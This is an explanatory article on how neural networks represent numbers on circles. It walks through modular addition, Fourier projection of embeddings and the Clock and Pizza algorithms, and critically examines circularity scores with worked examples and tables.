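# Circular representations of numbers in neural networks, and what they do and do not prove

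## What it means to say that a network stores numbers on a circle

A neural network looks up a list of learned coordinates for each number symbol it receives, and does all its later arithmetic on those coordinates. Since 2022, researchers have repeatedly found networks whose coordinates place the numbers on a circle when viewed from the right direction. Such a network could add as if on a clock, turning the hand by the first number and then by the second, but only some of them do. The circle alone therefore doesn't show how a network adds.

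### The vocabulary, on a clock face

A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts 3 hours ends at 1. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to introduce modular addition, which is ordinary addition except that the count wraps round at a fixed number p. Here p = 12, so 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12). Numbers with the same remainder after division by 12, such as 1 and 13, form one residue class. Each hour on a clock face takes up 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Adding these angles gives 390°, which is a full turn plus 30°, the position of 1.

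Suppose someone trains a network on this addition table. The network receives twelve symbols, or tokens, and represents each one with a vector called a token embedding, which often has several hundred coordinates. The embeddings start out random, and training adjusts them. Nothing in the input marks 3 as the neighbour of 2, so any order among the embeddings has to come from training.

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer keeps a vector at each token position, called the residual stream. This vector starts as the token's embedding, and every layer reads it and adds something to it. Attention layers carry information between positions, while multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers work on the vector at a single position (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*). In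 "10 + 3 =", the vector at the first position starts as the embedding of 10, and the vector at the equals sign must eventually carry the answer. A final matrix turns that vector into logits, one unnormalised score for each candidate answer. Our clock network produces twelve logits, and if it has learned the table, the one for 1 is the highest.

A circle may appear in the embeddings, in the residual stream halfway through the network, or in the final matrix. Researchers have not all looked in the same one of these places.

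Nobody can plot a vector of 256 coordinates, so researchers usually begin with principal components. The first is the direction along which the cloud of points spreads most, the second is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. A plot of the first two is the flat view that keeps the most spread. The calculation makes no use of the order of the numbers. If the twelve hours nonetheless come out in a ring, one can write the position of the number a in that plane as roughly

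(cos(2πka/p), sin(2πka/p)),

where the whole number k, the frequency, counts how many turns the points make as a runs through all p values. With k = 1 this is the familiar dial. With k = 5 each hour sits 150° on from the last, and the ring reads 12, 5, 10, 3, 8, 1, 6, 11, 4, 9, 2, 7. It is still a perfectly good circle for adding hours, but a less recognisable one. Trained networks often hold several such rings at once, each in its own plane. In one network that Zhong and colleagues trained with p = 59, consecutive numbers sit 17 places apart on one ring, 3 on another and 44 on a third.

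### The first sightings

Power, Burda and colleagues published the earliest of these pictures near the end of *Grokking* (2022). At OpenAI, they trained small two-layer transformers on incomplete tables of operations such as addition modulo 97. They were studying what is now called grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but only much later, sometimes suddenly, starts to get the remaining entries right. They plotted the rows of the output matrix, which supply the logits, using t-SNE, a technique that keeps near neighbours close on the page. When they joined each number to the number 8 greater, the line traced out the circular layout of modular addition. They describe the shapes as circles or cylinders. Only some networks showed clear structure, and they report that it was more apparent in networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Because t-SNE freely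 distorts larger distances, such a plot is better evidence of which numbers are neighbours than of a circular shape.

A few months later, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) looked at the input embeddings instead in *Towards Understanding Grokking*. They trained a transformer on 53 numbers, each embedded as 256 coordinates, and plotted the first two principal components of the embeddings during training. The plot showed no structure while the network had only memorised its training examples. A circle appeared when the network also began to get unseen sums right.

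Liu and colleagues offer an explanation, based on a simpler network, of why evenly spaced embeddings help a network answer sums it has not seen. Their network adds the embeddings of two numbers and passes the total to a decoder. If the embeddings of 5 and 9 add up to the same vector as those of 6 and 8, a decoder that has learned 6 + 8 must give the same answer for 5 + 9, even if it was never trained on that sum. Evenly spaced embeddings produce many such matches. Liu and colleagues worked this out for ordinary addition, where the embeddings settle on a straight line, and only conjectured that the principle carries over to transformers and modular sums. They also concede that no method of reducing dimensions is sure to find structure that exists, so a plot without a circle is weak evidence that the embeddings don't form one.

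Neel Nanda and colleagues went further in 2023 by analyzing a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113. According to Beckmann and Queloz, Nanda's team described a circuit that adds by rotation.

The networks described so far were trained only on small tables. Researchers later found similar shapes in language models, which learn from ordinary text. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in order around circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. For numerals, the evidence mostly shows representations that repeat at regular intervals. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) credit a 2024 study with showing that many transformers' embeddings of whole numbers vary with periods of 2, 5 and 10. They add that the same periods occur in language models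 of other designs and in word embeddings that predate the transformer.

### Five claims that often run together

"The network represents numbers on a circle" can mean any of the following.

1. The vectors vary periodically with the number.
2. The points lie near a circle in some plane.
3. The remainder can be read from the vectors.
4. The network uses that plane to produce its answers.
5. The network uses the plane by a particular algorithm.

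None of these claims establishes the next, but researchers often treat evidence for one as evidence for another further down the list. Fu and colleagues criticize researchers for looking at a frequency spectrum, which bears on the first claim, and concluding that the model has learned modular structure.

Periodic coordinates do not always trace a circle. A circle needs two waves of the same frequency and size, a quarter-cycle out of step. If each hour a on a clock has the coordinates cos(30°a) and sin(60°a), both coordinates repeat every twelve hours, but the points trace a figure of eight, and 3 and 9 land on the same spot. This is an example of a Lissajous curve. Zhong and colleagues found trained networks whose embeddings form Lissajous-like loops in three dimensions, and others whose embeddings fall along a line. Networks with non-circular embeddings can still get every held-out sum right,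 so the task does not require a circle either.

Whether a circle makes a remainder readable depends on which remainder it is and on how loosely "near" is defined. Odd and even hours alternate around an ordinary clock dial, so no single straight cut separates them. A position on the dial identifies the hour, but a linear probe (a small model trained to read a property from the vectors using only flat cuts) cannot use it to read the hour's remainder after division by 2.

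The looseness is the more serious trouble. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older recurrent design, on the same text. The LSTM's embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999 had the stronger component of period 10. Yet linear probes for the last digit did no better than guessing on the LSTM, while they did well on the transformer. The periodic signal concerns averages: the average vector of all numbers ending in 3, of all those ending in 4, and so on. Ten averages can sit in a tidy ring while the individual numbers scatter so widely that the groups overlap. A circle drawn through averages therefore promises nothing about single numbers. (The inference does hold in the other direction. Fu and colleagues prove that without any power at period T or its harmonics, no linear probe can beat chance on the remainder after division by T.)

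Recovering a circle from a network's activations does not prove that the network calculates with it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tests Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, on questions such as "what month is six months after August?" At the position of the word "August", the months lie on a circle, which a probe recovers in layer after layer. But the model doesn't seem to find the answer by moving six places around that circle. It combines the month and the offset at layer 18, at the last position in the question, where the probes find no reliable circle of months until layers 22 to 25. At layer 18, the model instead represents the number 14, the sum of 6 and 8, which later layers turn into February.

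The best evidence for this comes from transplanting the relevant part of the internal vector from a months question into a bare addition prompt. The model then tends to answer 14 and never answers with a month. Even for questions that the model gets wrong, such as twenty months after October (10 + 20 = 30), the transplant produced the correct sum in 63% of cases.

Engels and colleagues had reported, from their own interventions, that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B do use the circles of days and months for such questions. This may conflict less with the result of Feucht and colleagues than it appears to. An addition step needs "August" as an input, so disturbing the circle of months could well change the answer even if the addition itself uses plain numbers. The claim that "the network uses the circle" is too vague unless it specifies where and for which step. Feucht and colleagues also studied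 only one model and do not claim that its mechanism is general.

Two networks can both depend on circles and still use different algorithms. Zhong and colleagues compared two networks trained on the same sums modulo 59, both with circular embeddings. When they kept only the first six principal components, which amount to three circles, one network retained 91.4% accuracy and the other 100%, so both were clearly using the circles to compute their answers. The network with 100% accuracy adds the angles of its two inputs (the Clock algorithm), while the other averages the two points and reads the direction of the midpoint (the Pizza algorithm). On a twelve-hour dial, 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction to read, but adding their angles works as well as it does for any other pair.

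### The researcher's circle and the network's circle

The word "represents" tends to blur a distinction behind the last two steps. A network with p = 59 and embeddings of 128 coordinates has 7,552 numbers in its embedding table. If the points lie on a circle, a researcher can summarise much of that table with two directions, a radius and the whole number k. This is a real discovery about the table, but it does not establish that the network itself holds the quantity as an angle, which would mean that its later layers work with the angle.

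Beckmann and Queloz discuss an objection that illustrates the difference between containing a pattern and representing it. A climate model may have no variable for a jet stream, yet the jet stream is still there in the simulated winds, and someone who knows what to look for could build a classifier to find it. Even so, one would hardly say that the model represents jet streams. The same doubt can arise about any pattern that a researcher extracts from a network, including a circle.

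Drawing on recent philosophical work on representation, they reply that extraction is not enough. An internal pattern represents something if it plays a causal role in the network's behaviour and the network uses it in a way that explains why the network succeeds. This suggests a fairly concrete test for a circle of numbers, in which moving the point some distance round the circle should change the answer to match.

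Llama-3.1-8B has both kinds of circle. The circle of months is a good summary of how the vectors for month names are arranged, but Feucht and colleagues could not find it at the layer where the addition happens. They did find other circles there, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which encode the running sum. A set of 28 neurons falls into groups by period, and each group writes into the plane of its own period. Switching off those 28 neurons cut the model's accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%. These circles therefore look much more like the network's own way of representing the quantity than the circle of months does.

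Calling the representation a circle implies slightly more than the points show. A clock hand passes through every angle between 2 and 3, but a network trained on twelve symbols has only twelve points, and the researcher draws the curve that joins them. Whether the positions in between mean anything has to be tested. Engels and colleagues tested this for the days of the week in Mistral 7B and report that the circle represents time as continuous. In a small network trained only on addition modulo p, no input ever falls between two numbers, so a polygon with p corners would describe the embeddings just as well.

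## Projecting embeddings onto cosine and sine waves

A ring of numbers may not lie along the first principal components, so a researcher can instead search for it one frequency at a time with the discrete Fourier transform. Audio software uses the same transform to split a recording into pitches. Here the numbers 0 to p − 1 take the place of successive moments in the recording.

### The calculation

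E(n) denotes the embedding of the number n. The p embeddings form the rows of a matrix E, so each column lists the values of one coordinate as n runs from 0 to p − 1.

Now pick a frequency k and form two waves over the numbers, cos(2πkn/p) and sin(2πkn/p). Multiply each embedding by the height of the wave at that number, and add up the results:

u = Σ cos(2πkn/p) E(n)

v = Σ sin(2πkn/p) E(n)

The sums run over all p numbers, and u and v are vectors with as many coordinates as an embedding. If a coordinate rises and falls in step with the cosine wave, its products are nearly all positive and add up to a large entry in u. If it follows a wave of some other frequency, the products cancel. So u is the direction in embedding space that goes with the cosine wave, and v is the one that goes with the sine wave. (Many papers write the pair as a single complex vector, whose real part is u and whose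 imaginary part is −v.)

The Fourier power at frequency k is the sum of the squared lengths, |u|² + |v|². The embedding's spectrum is the graph of this power against k, and a spike is a frequency whose power is well above that of its neighbours.

The last step is to plot each number n. Its horizontal coordinate is the dot product of E(n) with u, divided by the length of u, and its vertical coordinate is computed the same way from v.

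### Ten numbers at frequency 3

Take p = 10 and k = 3. Each number sits 108° on from the one before it, which gives these angles and wave heights:

| n | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle | 0° | 108° | 216° | 324° | 72° | 180° | 288° | 36° | 144° | 252° |
| Cosine | 1 | −0.31 | −0.81 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | −0.81 | −0.31 |
| Sine | 0 | 0.95 | −0.59 | −0.59 | 0.95 | 0 | −0.95 | 0.59 | 0.59 | −0.95 |

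Suppose the embeddings have three coordinates. The first is twice the cosine row, the second is twice the sine row, and the third is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones. The embedding of 2 is then (−1.62, −1.18, 1), which shows no obvious pattern. But the sums at k = 3 are u = (10, 0, 0) and v = (0, 10, 0), with a power of 200, while at k = 1, 2 and 4 both sums are zero. Plotting the numbers along u and v puts them on a circle of radius 2, in the order 0, 7, 4, 1, 8, 5, 2, 9, 6, 3.

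In a real network, the ring would be tilted, spreading it across several hundred coordinates. The method would still work because u and v tilt with the ring.

Neighbours on this ring differ by 7 because 3 × 7 = 21, which is 1 more than a multiple of 10. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives the general rule that the step between neighbours is the number that leaves remainder 1 when multiplied by k and then divided by p. At p = 59, Zhong and colleagues found a ring with k = 17, where neighbours also differ by 7 (17 × 7 = 119 = 2 × 59 + 1), and one with k = 3, where they differ by 20.

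Replacing frequency k with p − k leaves the cosine wave unchanged and turns the sine wave upside down, so the plot shows a mirror image of the same circle. When p = 10, for example, frequency 7 adds nothing to frequency 3. It gives the mirrored circle, with the numbers in the order 0, 3, 6, 9, 2, 5, 8, 1, 4, 7. A prime p above 2 therefore has only (p − 1)/2 distinct frequencies, or 29 for p = 59. Zhong and colleagues label their third ring 44, but they could also have labeled it 15.

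When p isn't prime, some frequencies don't place the numbers at p distinct points on a circle. For p = 10 and k = 5, the period is 10/5 = 2, so each number sits 180° on from the last. The sine of any multiple of 180° is zero, so v vanishes. All the even numbers land on one point and all the odd numbers on another, which makes "a circle of period 2" a loose description. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, fitted waves of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 to the internal vectors of GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. They report that the sine part at period 2 has negligible size, as it must for whole numbers.

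At k = 2 the period is 5. Each number sits 72° further around the circle than the one before, so two numbers share each of the five positions: 0 with 5, 1 with 6, 2 with 7, 3 with 8 and 4 with 9. Even a clean circle therefore doesn't distinguish 2 from 7. If p is prime, every frequency gives each number its own position, which is why Ding and colleagues use prime p in their main experiments.

In language models, by contrast, many numbers can share a position on a wave. Over the numbers 0 to 999, a wave of period 10 repeats 100 times and has only ten positions, each shared by the 100 numbers with the same last digit. Information about the last digit also appears at shorter periods. For example, the last digit determines whether a number is odd or even, and that information appears at period 2. Fu and colleagues therefore add up the power at period 10 and all its harmonics, including periods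 5 and 2, to measure how far apart the ten last-digit groups are on average.

### Circle, ellipse or line

Write θ for the angle 2πkn/p. Leaving aside period 2, the part of E(n) that varies at frequency k is (2/p)(u cos θ + v sin θ). Its squared distance from the centre is, up to a constant factor,

|u|² cos²θ + |v|² sin²θ + 2(u·v) cos θ sin θ.

On a circle, the squared distance from the center must be the same at every angle. It is |u|² at θ = 0° and |v|² at 90°, so u and v must have equal length. At 45° it is the average of those two values plus u·v, so u·v must be zero, meaning u and v are perpendicular. If both conditions hold, the squared distance is |u|² at every angle and the curve is a circle. If either fails, the curve is an ellipse, which flattens into a line segment when u and v lie along the same line.

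In the ten-number example, halving the second coordinate of every embedding shrinks v to (0, 5, 0), which gives an ellipse twice as long as it is wide. Replacing the second coordinate with a copy of the first makes v zero. All ten numbers then lie on a line, where 1 coincides with 9, 2 with 8, 3 with 7 and 4 with 6.

Fourier power can't distinguish these shapes. Directions of lengths 5 and 5 give a power of 50, and so do directions of lengths 7 and 1, but the second pair produces an ellipse at least seven times as long as it is wide. Measuring roundness requires a separate circularity score. In an extreme case from real data, Fu and colleagues counted how often each number appears in a training corpus. The Fourier spectrum of these counts has spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, much like those of a language model's embeddings. But each number has only one count, so the counts are one-dimensional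 and can't form a circle.

The plot has its own weakness because the dot product of E(n) with u includes everything in the embedding that points along u. If the directions of another frequency overlap with u, that frequency's waves change the plotted coordinates and push the points off the curve. A clean ring therefore requires the planes of different frequencies to be roughly perpendicular. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked this for GPT-J and found that their fitted directions were mostly perpendicular. The exception was the sine wave of period 100, whose direction was similar to that of the straight-line trend they fitted alongside the waves.

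They also plot the numbers in a different kind of coordinate. After fitting a direction to each wave, they apply the pseudo-inverse of the fit, a matrix that estimates how much of each wave a given vector contains. This corrects for overlap between the fitted directions, but it also removes any stretching. An ellipse in the model's own space comes out as a circle, because the axes now measure cosine and sine rather than distance. Such a plot can show how tightly the numbers gather around their expected places. Checking whether the original figure is round requires the lengths of the fitted directions and the angles between them.

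### Every embedding is a sum of waves

For odd p, any set of p vectors satisfies

E(n) = average + (2/p) Σ [u cos(2πkn/p) + v sin(2πkn/p)],

where the sum now runs over the frequencies k = 1 to (p − 1)/2, each with its own u and v. This is an identity, with no error term. Each column of the matrix holds p values, and the formula offers p waves to match them, counting the constant as one. A list of telephone numbers would fit just as exactly.

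Random vectors also decompose into circles of different frequencies (strictly speaking, ellipses), so finding this decomposition in an embedding means nothing. Random vectors spread their power over all the frequencies, though, and Ding and colleagues see roughly equal power across the spectrum before training starts. A trained embedding needs explaining when it has most of its power in a few frequencies.

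The best-known spectrum of this sort comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They gave their modulo-113 transformer 128-coordinate embeddings, trained it on 30% of the possible pairs and took the Fourier transform of the embedding matrix. Only six of the 56 distinct frequencies had more than negligible size. Five of these (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) also appeared in later parts of the network. The sixth didn't seem to play any significant part after the embedding, so a spike in the spectrum doesn't prove that the network goes on to use that frequency.

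Using several rings helps a network tell numbers apart. One ring already gives each number its own place, but at p = 113 those places can be very close together. On the ring with k = 14, the numbers 0 and 8 are about 3° apart, so a small error would confuse them. On the ring with k = 35, they are about 172° apart. Combining the two rings therefore separates 0 from 8 easily, and further rings separate pairs that are close on both, such as 0 and 16.

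Nanda and colleagues also tracked the spectrum's sparsity during training, using the Gini coefficient, which rises as a few frequencies take a larger share of the total. The coefficient stayed fairly flat while the network memorised its examples, and rose sharply only between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes through the data, when accuracy on unseen sums also jumped. But the network had begun to depend on its key frequencies well before that, since deleting them from the logits already hurt its performance on the training examples. A network can therefore have a working periodic mechanism even when its spectrum lacks sharp spikes, because leftovers from memorisation can obscure it.

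Later results make spikes look less special. Fu and colleagues found them in every language model they examined, including the LSTM from which their linear probes couldn't read remainders. There is also no agreed definition of a spike. Nanda and colleagues plot lengths where others plot squared lengths, while Fu and colleagues divide by the median over all frequencies and look for a visible peak, so spike heights can't be compared across papers.

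The range of numbers also matters. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a spike at period 2 in GPT-J when they used the 360 numbers from 0 to 359, but not when they added one more. The transform only tests waves that complete a whole number of cycles over the range. Over 361 numbers, a wave of period 2 would complete 180.5 cycles, midway between two available frequencies, each of which picks up only about 40% of its power. That would shrink a spike considerably but might not erase it. Periods 5 and 10 are affected much less, because 72.2 and 36.1 cycles are closer to whole numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark treat this sensitivity as a limitation of their Fourier analysis, which they call preliminary, and base their case for period 2 on later interventions. They are also wary of spikes at low frequencies, and chose the period of 100 partly because we count in tens.

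### Using the order of the numbers, or ignoring it

Projecting embeddings onto the waves cos(2πkn/p) and sin(2πkn/p) takes the order of the numbers into account, which principal component analysis does not. Shuffling the rows of the embedding matrix would change the Fourier spectrum but leave the principal components unchanged.

Principal component analysis and Fourier projection often find the same rings. Ding and colleagues plotted one trained embedding along its first ten principal components, taken in pairs, and then along its strongest frequencies. The steps between neighbouring numbers matched across the two sets of plots, but the Fourier plots showed the circles more clearly. The researchers describe the principal components as a loose approximation of the Fourier circles.

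*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) shows that the agreement is exact when the dot product of two vectors depends only on how far apart their numbers are round the cycle, so that 0 and 1 are exactly as similar as 6 and 7. Each row of the Gram matrix, the table of all these dot products, is then a copy of the row above, shifted by one place. The natural axes of any such table are cosine and sine waves, which come in pairs of equal size, and each pair traces a circle. The paper proves this for word embeddings of cyclic concepts such as the months.

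Trained embeddings satisfy the condition only roughly, so the principal components can obscure a ring that exists in the embeddings. If two rings of different frequencies have almost the same radius, their four directions have almost the same variance, and each component may blend both rings. If one ring is stretched into an ellipse, its short axis may rank below both axes of the next ring. Plotting the first component against the second then mixes two frequencies in a Lissajous curve. Karkada and colleagues find such curves in word embeddings of historical years, but years form a line with two ends rather than a cycle, so their waves don't come in matched pairs to begin with.

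The Fourier method avoids these mix-ups, but a picture made with it is weaker evidence. Principal component analysis doesn't use the order of the numbers, so if it produces a ring with the numbers in a regular order, that order comes from the embedding. The Fourier calculation does use the order, and it returns a u and a v for every k, whatever the embedding contains. With enough coordinates, even random vectors can produce a convincing ring. A sensible control is to scramble the order and repeat the calculation. Kantamneni and Tegmark did this with their fit to GPT-J and found that the scrambled version, unlike the real one, had no effect when they inserted it into the model.

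The order of the numbers must also suit the task. Counting order suits addition. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026), which studies transformers trained on multiplication, instead computes Fourier power separately within classes of related numbers, each with its own cyclic structure. It also plots the first three principal components, which show repeated curved patterns, but presents these plots as a qualitative check. It bases its claims on the Fourier measurements and the number of dimensions each class occupies. This seems the right way to use the two methods, because principal components can reveal an unexpected shape and the Fourier calculation can measure it.

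### Which frequencies remain after training

Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks from different random starting points and got different frequencies each time. One network used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. When p is prime, no frequency suits the task better than another, because renaming every number n as kn (mod p) puts the ring of frequency k in ordinary counting order and leaves every sum correct. In a network trained only on such sums, the choice of frequencies must therefore come from the random start and the course of training.

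Ding and colleagues studied this choice of frequencies in small networks with p = 59. Each network passes the 128-coordinate embeddings of its two inputs to a multi-layer perceptron. All 29 frequencies start with similar power, but usually only three to five have any power left at the end of training. In plots of the other frequencies, the points shrink towards the centre. The researchers compare the frequencies to species competing for limited resources, with large initial power as one kind of fitness.

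To test the comparison, they took ten random initial embeddings and trained from each 50 times, varying the other starting weights and the training examples. The more power a frequency had at the start, the more often it survived, with a correlation of 0.85. They then raised or lowered the power of one frequency in the initial embedding. A frequency well above the average survived almost every time and one well below it rarely did, so initial power helps determine whether a frequency survives. Early growth matters too. A simple classifier that used each frequency's initial power and its change over the first few steps separated survivors from the rest with 83.8% accuracy, which leaves a fair amount to chance or to causes they didn't measure.

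The ecological comparison is weaker for interactions between frequencies. Ding and colleagues first tried equations like those ecologists use for predators and prey, in which growth depends on products of two populations. These had so many free parameters that they overfitted. A simpler linear model, in which each frequency's growth depends on a weighted sum of the current power of all frequencies, worked well. In the fitted model, some pairs of frequencies slow each other's growth and others increase it. But as Ding and colleagues point out, any sufficiently wide network should have roughly linear dynamics, so the good fit is little evidence of competition in particular.

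More coordinates per embedding led to more surviving rings, and stronger weight decay led to fewer. With no weight decay, every frequency survived and the network failed to generalise. A network can learn the task with fewer than the usual three to five rings. A trained network cut down to two rings made considerable errors, but one that began training with only its two strongest frequencies learned the task almost perfectly with those two. A network that started with a single frequency regained others during training and ended with four, and no network settled on one ring.

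He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, have since explained the competition mathematically, in a simpler network and at the level of single neurons. Each hidden neuron has a list of input weights and a list of output weights, with an entry for every number. Both lists start as a mixture of all frequencies and end as a wave of a single frequency. He, Wang and colleagues prove that a frequency is likely to win if it starts out large and its input and output waves start close to their final alignment, because its lead over the other frequencies grows exponentially. The proofs mostly concern neurons that square their input, while the experiments use the more common ReLU neurons, which pass positive inputs through and set negative ones to zero.

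In the main experiment, with p = 23 and 512 neurons, the neurons settle on different frequencies and together use all 11 possible ones. Summing the power over all neurons could therefore give a nearly flat spectrum, even though each neuron follows an almost perfect wave.

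## Scores for how circular an embedding is

Researchers who train hundreds of networks need a score they can use instead of inspecting every plot. When Zhong and colleagues compared how transformers add modulo 59, many of their trained networks didn't seem to have circular embeddings, so they used a circularity score to set those networks aside. The score tests whether each of the leading principal components is a single wave. This condition is weaker than being a circle in one way and stricter in another, so the score can be high for an embedding that isn't a circle and low for one that is.

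### The circularity score

Take the first principal component and write v(n) for the position of the number n along it. For each frequency k from 1 to p − 1, compute

share(k) = 2 [(Σ v(n) cos(2πkn/p))² + (Σ v(n) sin(2πkn/p))²] / (p Σ v(n)²)

and keep the largest value. Repeat this for the second, third and fourth components. The circularity is the average of the four results.

The square bracket is the Fourier power of one component at frequency k, and the rest of the formula turns it into a fraction of that component's total variation. Suppose the component is a pure cosine, v(n) = cos(2π·3n/59). The squares of a cosine average one half, so Σ v(n)² = 59/2 = 29.5. At k = 3 the cosine sum is this same sum of squares, 29.5, and the sine sum is zero. The share is then 2 × 29.5² / (59 × 29.5) = 1. Random embeddings score about 0.14 at p = 59, because the strongest of the 29 frequencies accounts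 for about that much of a random component's variation by chance.

The formula has a factor of 2 because frequencies k and p − k describe the same wave, and each holds half of its power. If p is even, the frequency p/2 has no partner, so the formula counts it twice. With p = 10, a component that alternates between 1 and −1 gets 2 × 10² / (10 × 10) = 2. The score therefore stays within the range of 0 to 1 that Zhong and colleagues give only when p is odd. Their results all use p = 59, so they are unaffected. For an even p, one alternating component and three with shares of 0.67 would average about 1, a score that looks perfect.

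### How many networks passed

Zhong and colleagues counted a network as circular if it scored at least 99.5%. The Clock and Pizza networks they studied most closely both scored about 99.8%.

The researchers trained each transformer on 80% of the 3,481 possible sums for 20,000 passes, and discarded any that then made a mistake on the remaining 20%. They varied how freely the network could direct its attention and, in some runs, its width. Of the one-layer transformers, 34.31% were circular, compared with 9.95% of those with two layers, 11.55% with three and 6.08% with four. In simple networks without attention, joining the two embeddings end to end instead of adding them made a non-circular result more likely.

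Zhong and colleagues used the score as a filter. Their main maps of where the Clock and Pizza algorithms occur include only networks that passed, which for one-layer transformers is about a third of the successful runs. The maps are drawn with two other scores, gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance.

The score uses four particular directions and doesn't search over planes, so a network can fail the test even when its embeddings contain good circles. The figures therefore don't show that two thirds of one-layer networks, and around nine tenths of deeper ones, have no circles. Zhong and colleagues encourage this misreading when they describe non-circular networks as ones whose embeddings "do not form a circle when projected onto any plane".

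The threshold is also strict. The four components must average 99.5%, so their shortfalls from 100% can add up to at most 2 percentage points. A network with 98% of each component's variation at one frequency would fail, even though most people would call its plot a circle. Its points would typically stray from the ideal wave by only about 14% of the wave's typical size.

### Three embeddings that the score gets wrong

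If an embedding has one perfect ring and a little random noise in its other coordinates, its first two components are pure waves and score 1 each. The third and fourth contain only noise and score about 0.14 each, so the circularity is about 0.57. Making the noise fainter doesn't raise the score, because the formula divides by each component's own variation and counts all four equally. A network whose only structure is one clean ring therefore can't pass.

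Even two clean rings may not be enough, because principal component analysis can blend rings of equal or nearly equal radius. It might return

cos(2πjn/p) + cos(2πkn/p), cos(2πjn/p) − cos(2πkn/p)

and the matching pair of sines, where j and k are the two frequencies. Each component then has half its variation at each frequency, and the circularity is 0.5. This is the worst case for two rings. If the axes fall at random, the average is about 0.75, which is still far below the threshold.

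A worse error is a high score for an embedding that contains no circle. Suppose the embedding of n has the four coordinates 4cos θ, 3cos 2θ, 2cos 3θ and cos 4θ, with θ = 2πn/59. Principal component analysis returns these coordinates unchanged. Each is a pure wave, so the circularity is a perfect 1. Yet no two of them have the same frequency, and a plot of the first against the second is an arc of a parabola. Since a cosine has the same value at θ and −θ, the numbers n and 59 − n, such as 1 and 58, also have identical embeddings, and a network with this embedding could not tell them apart.

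### Why some embeddings look like Lissajous curves

Zhong and colleagues left the non-circular embeddings unexplained. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) claim to explain them by computing the Fourier transform of each principal component and placing it next to the usual plot.

In one multi-layer perceptron trained on addition modulo 91, the first and second components of the embedding both have frequency 35, the third and fourth have frequency 8, and the fifth and sixth have frequency 25. Plotting the two components of any of these pairs against each other gives a circle. Plotting components with different frequencies, such as the first and third, gives a Lissajous curve. Only three of the 15 possible pairs have matching frequencies, so most of the plots would show Lissajous curves even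 though the embedding is made of three circles.

Karkada and colleagues found Lissajous curves in word embeddings. They predict that any two principal components of those embeddings will trace a curve of the form x = A sin(at), y = B sin(bt + δ), which can be a circle only if a = b.

McCracken and colleagues' claim that their account covers all the non-circular embeddings seems too strong. Zhong's score examines each component separately, so plotting mismatched components together can make a plot look strange but can't lower the score. A network fails the test only if at least one component isn't close to a single wave. A network like the example from McCracken and colleagues, with four leading components at 35, 35, 8 and 8, should pass easily.

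One of the two non-circular networks that Zhong and colleagues illustrate has a first component that looks like a straight line once the numbers are suitably reordered. This line involves only one component, so a mismatched pair can't explain it. A component that rose in equal steps through all 59 numbers would have only 61% of its variation at its strongest frequency, with the rest at multiples of that frequency. McCracken and colleagues report neurons that combine a frequency with its multiples in about a quarter of their runs, and such neurons might produce components of this kind. They don't test that connection, and their worked example comes from a single random seed. It is still unknown how many of the failed networks contain hidden circles.

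McCracken and colleagues found that deeper networks learn slightly fewer frequencies. This could lower the pass rate for deep transformers even if their rings are just as round, because a single ring with only noise around it can't pass. The effect is probably small, since they rarely found networks that relied on a single frequency.

### Measuring power and roundness directly

Working with the Fourier directions u and v from the start avoids the blending problem. The simplest measure is the share of the embedding's total variation at its strongest frequency, or at its strongest few. This share doesn't depend on how principal component analysis places its axes, so two equal rings correctly appear as two frequencies with half the variation each.

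A power share says nothing about shape, which is why the four-cosine embedding also does well on it. Roundness depends on the lengths of u and v and on the angle between them. One can combine these in a single number, the ratio of the ellipse's short axis to its long axis:

axis ratio = √((S − D) / (S + D))

where S = |u|² + |v|² and D = √((|u|² − |v|²)² + 4(u·v)²). A circle has a ratio of 1 and a line segment has a ratio of 0. Comparing lengths alone would miss some ellipses. If u and v both have length 5 but meet at 60°, then S = 50 and D = 25, and the ratio is about 0.58.

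The table gives these scores for five embeddings with p = 59. The axis ratio is for the strongest frequency.

| Embedding | Circularity | Share of strongest frequency | Share of two strongest | Axis ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rings with radii 2 and 1 | 1 | 80% | 100% | 1 |
| Two equal rings, fully blended | 0.5 | 50% | 100% | 1 |
| One ring and faint noise | 0.57 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 1 |
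| Four cosines of sizes 4, 3, 2 and 1 | 1 | 53% | 83% | 0 |
| Random, with 128 coordinates | 0.14 | about 4% | about 8% | about 0.9 |

The random embeddings in the last row give a fairly round figure at every frequency because two random vectors in 128 dimensions are usually close to perpendicular and close to equal in length. A high axis ratio is therefore not evidence of a circular embedding unless the frequency also has a large share of the power.

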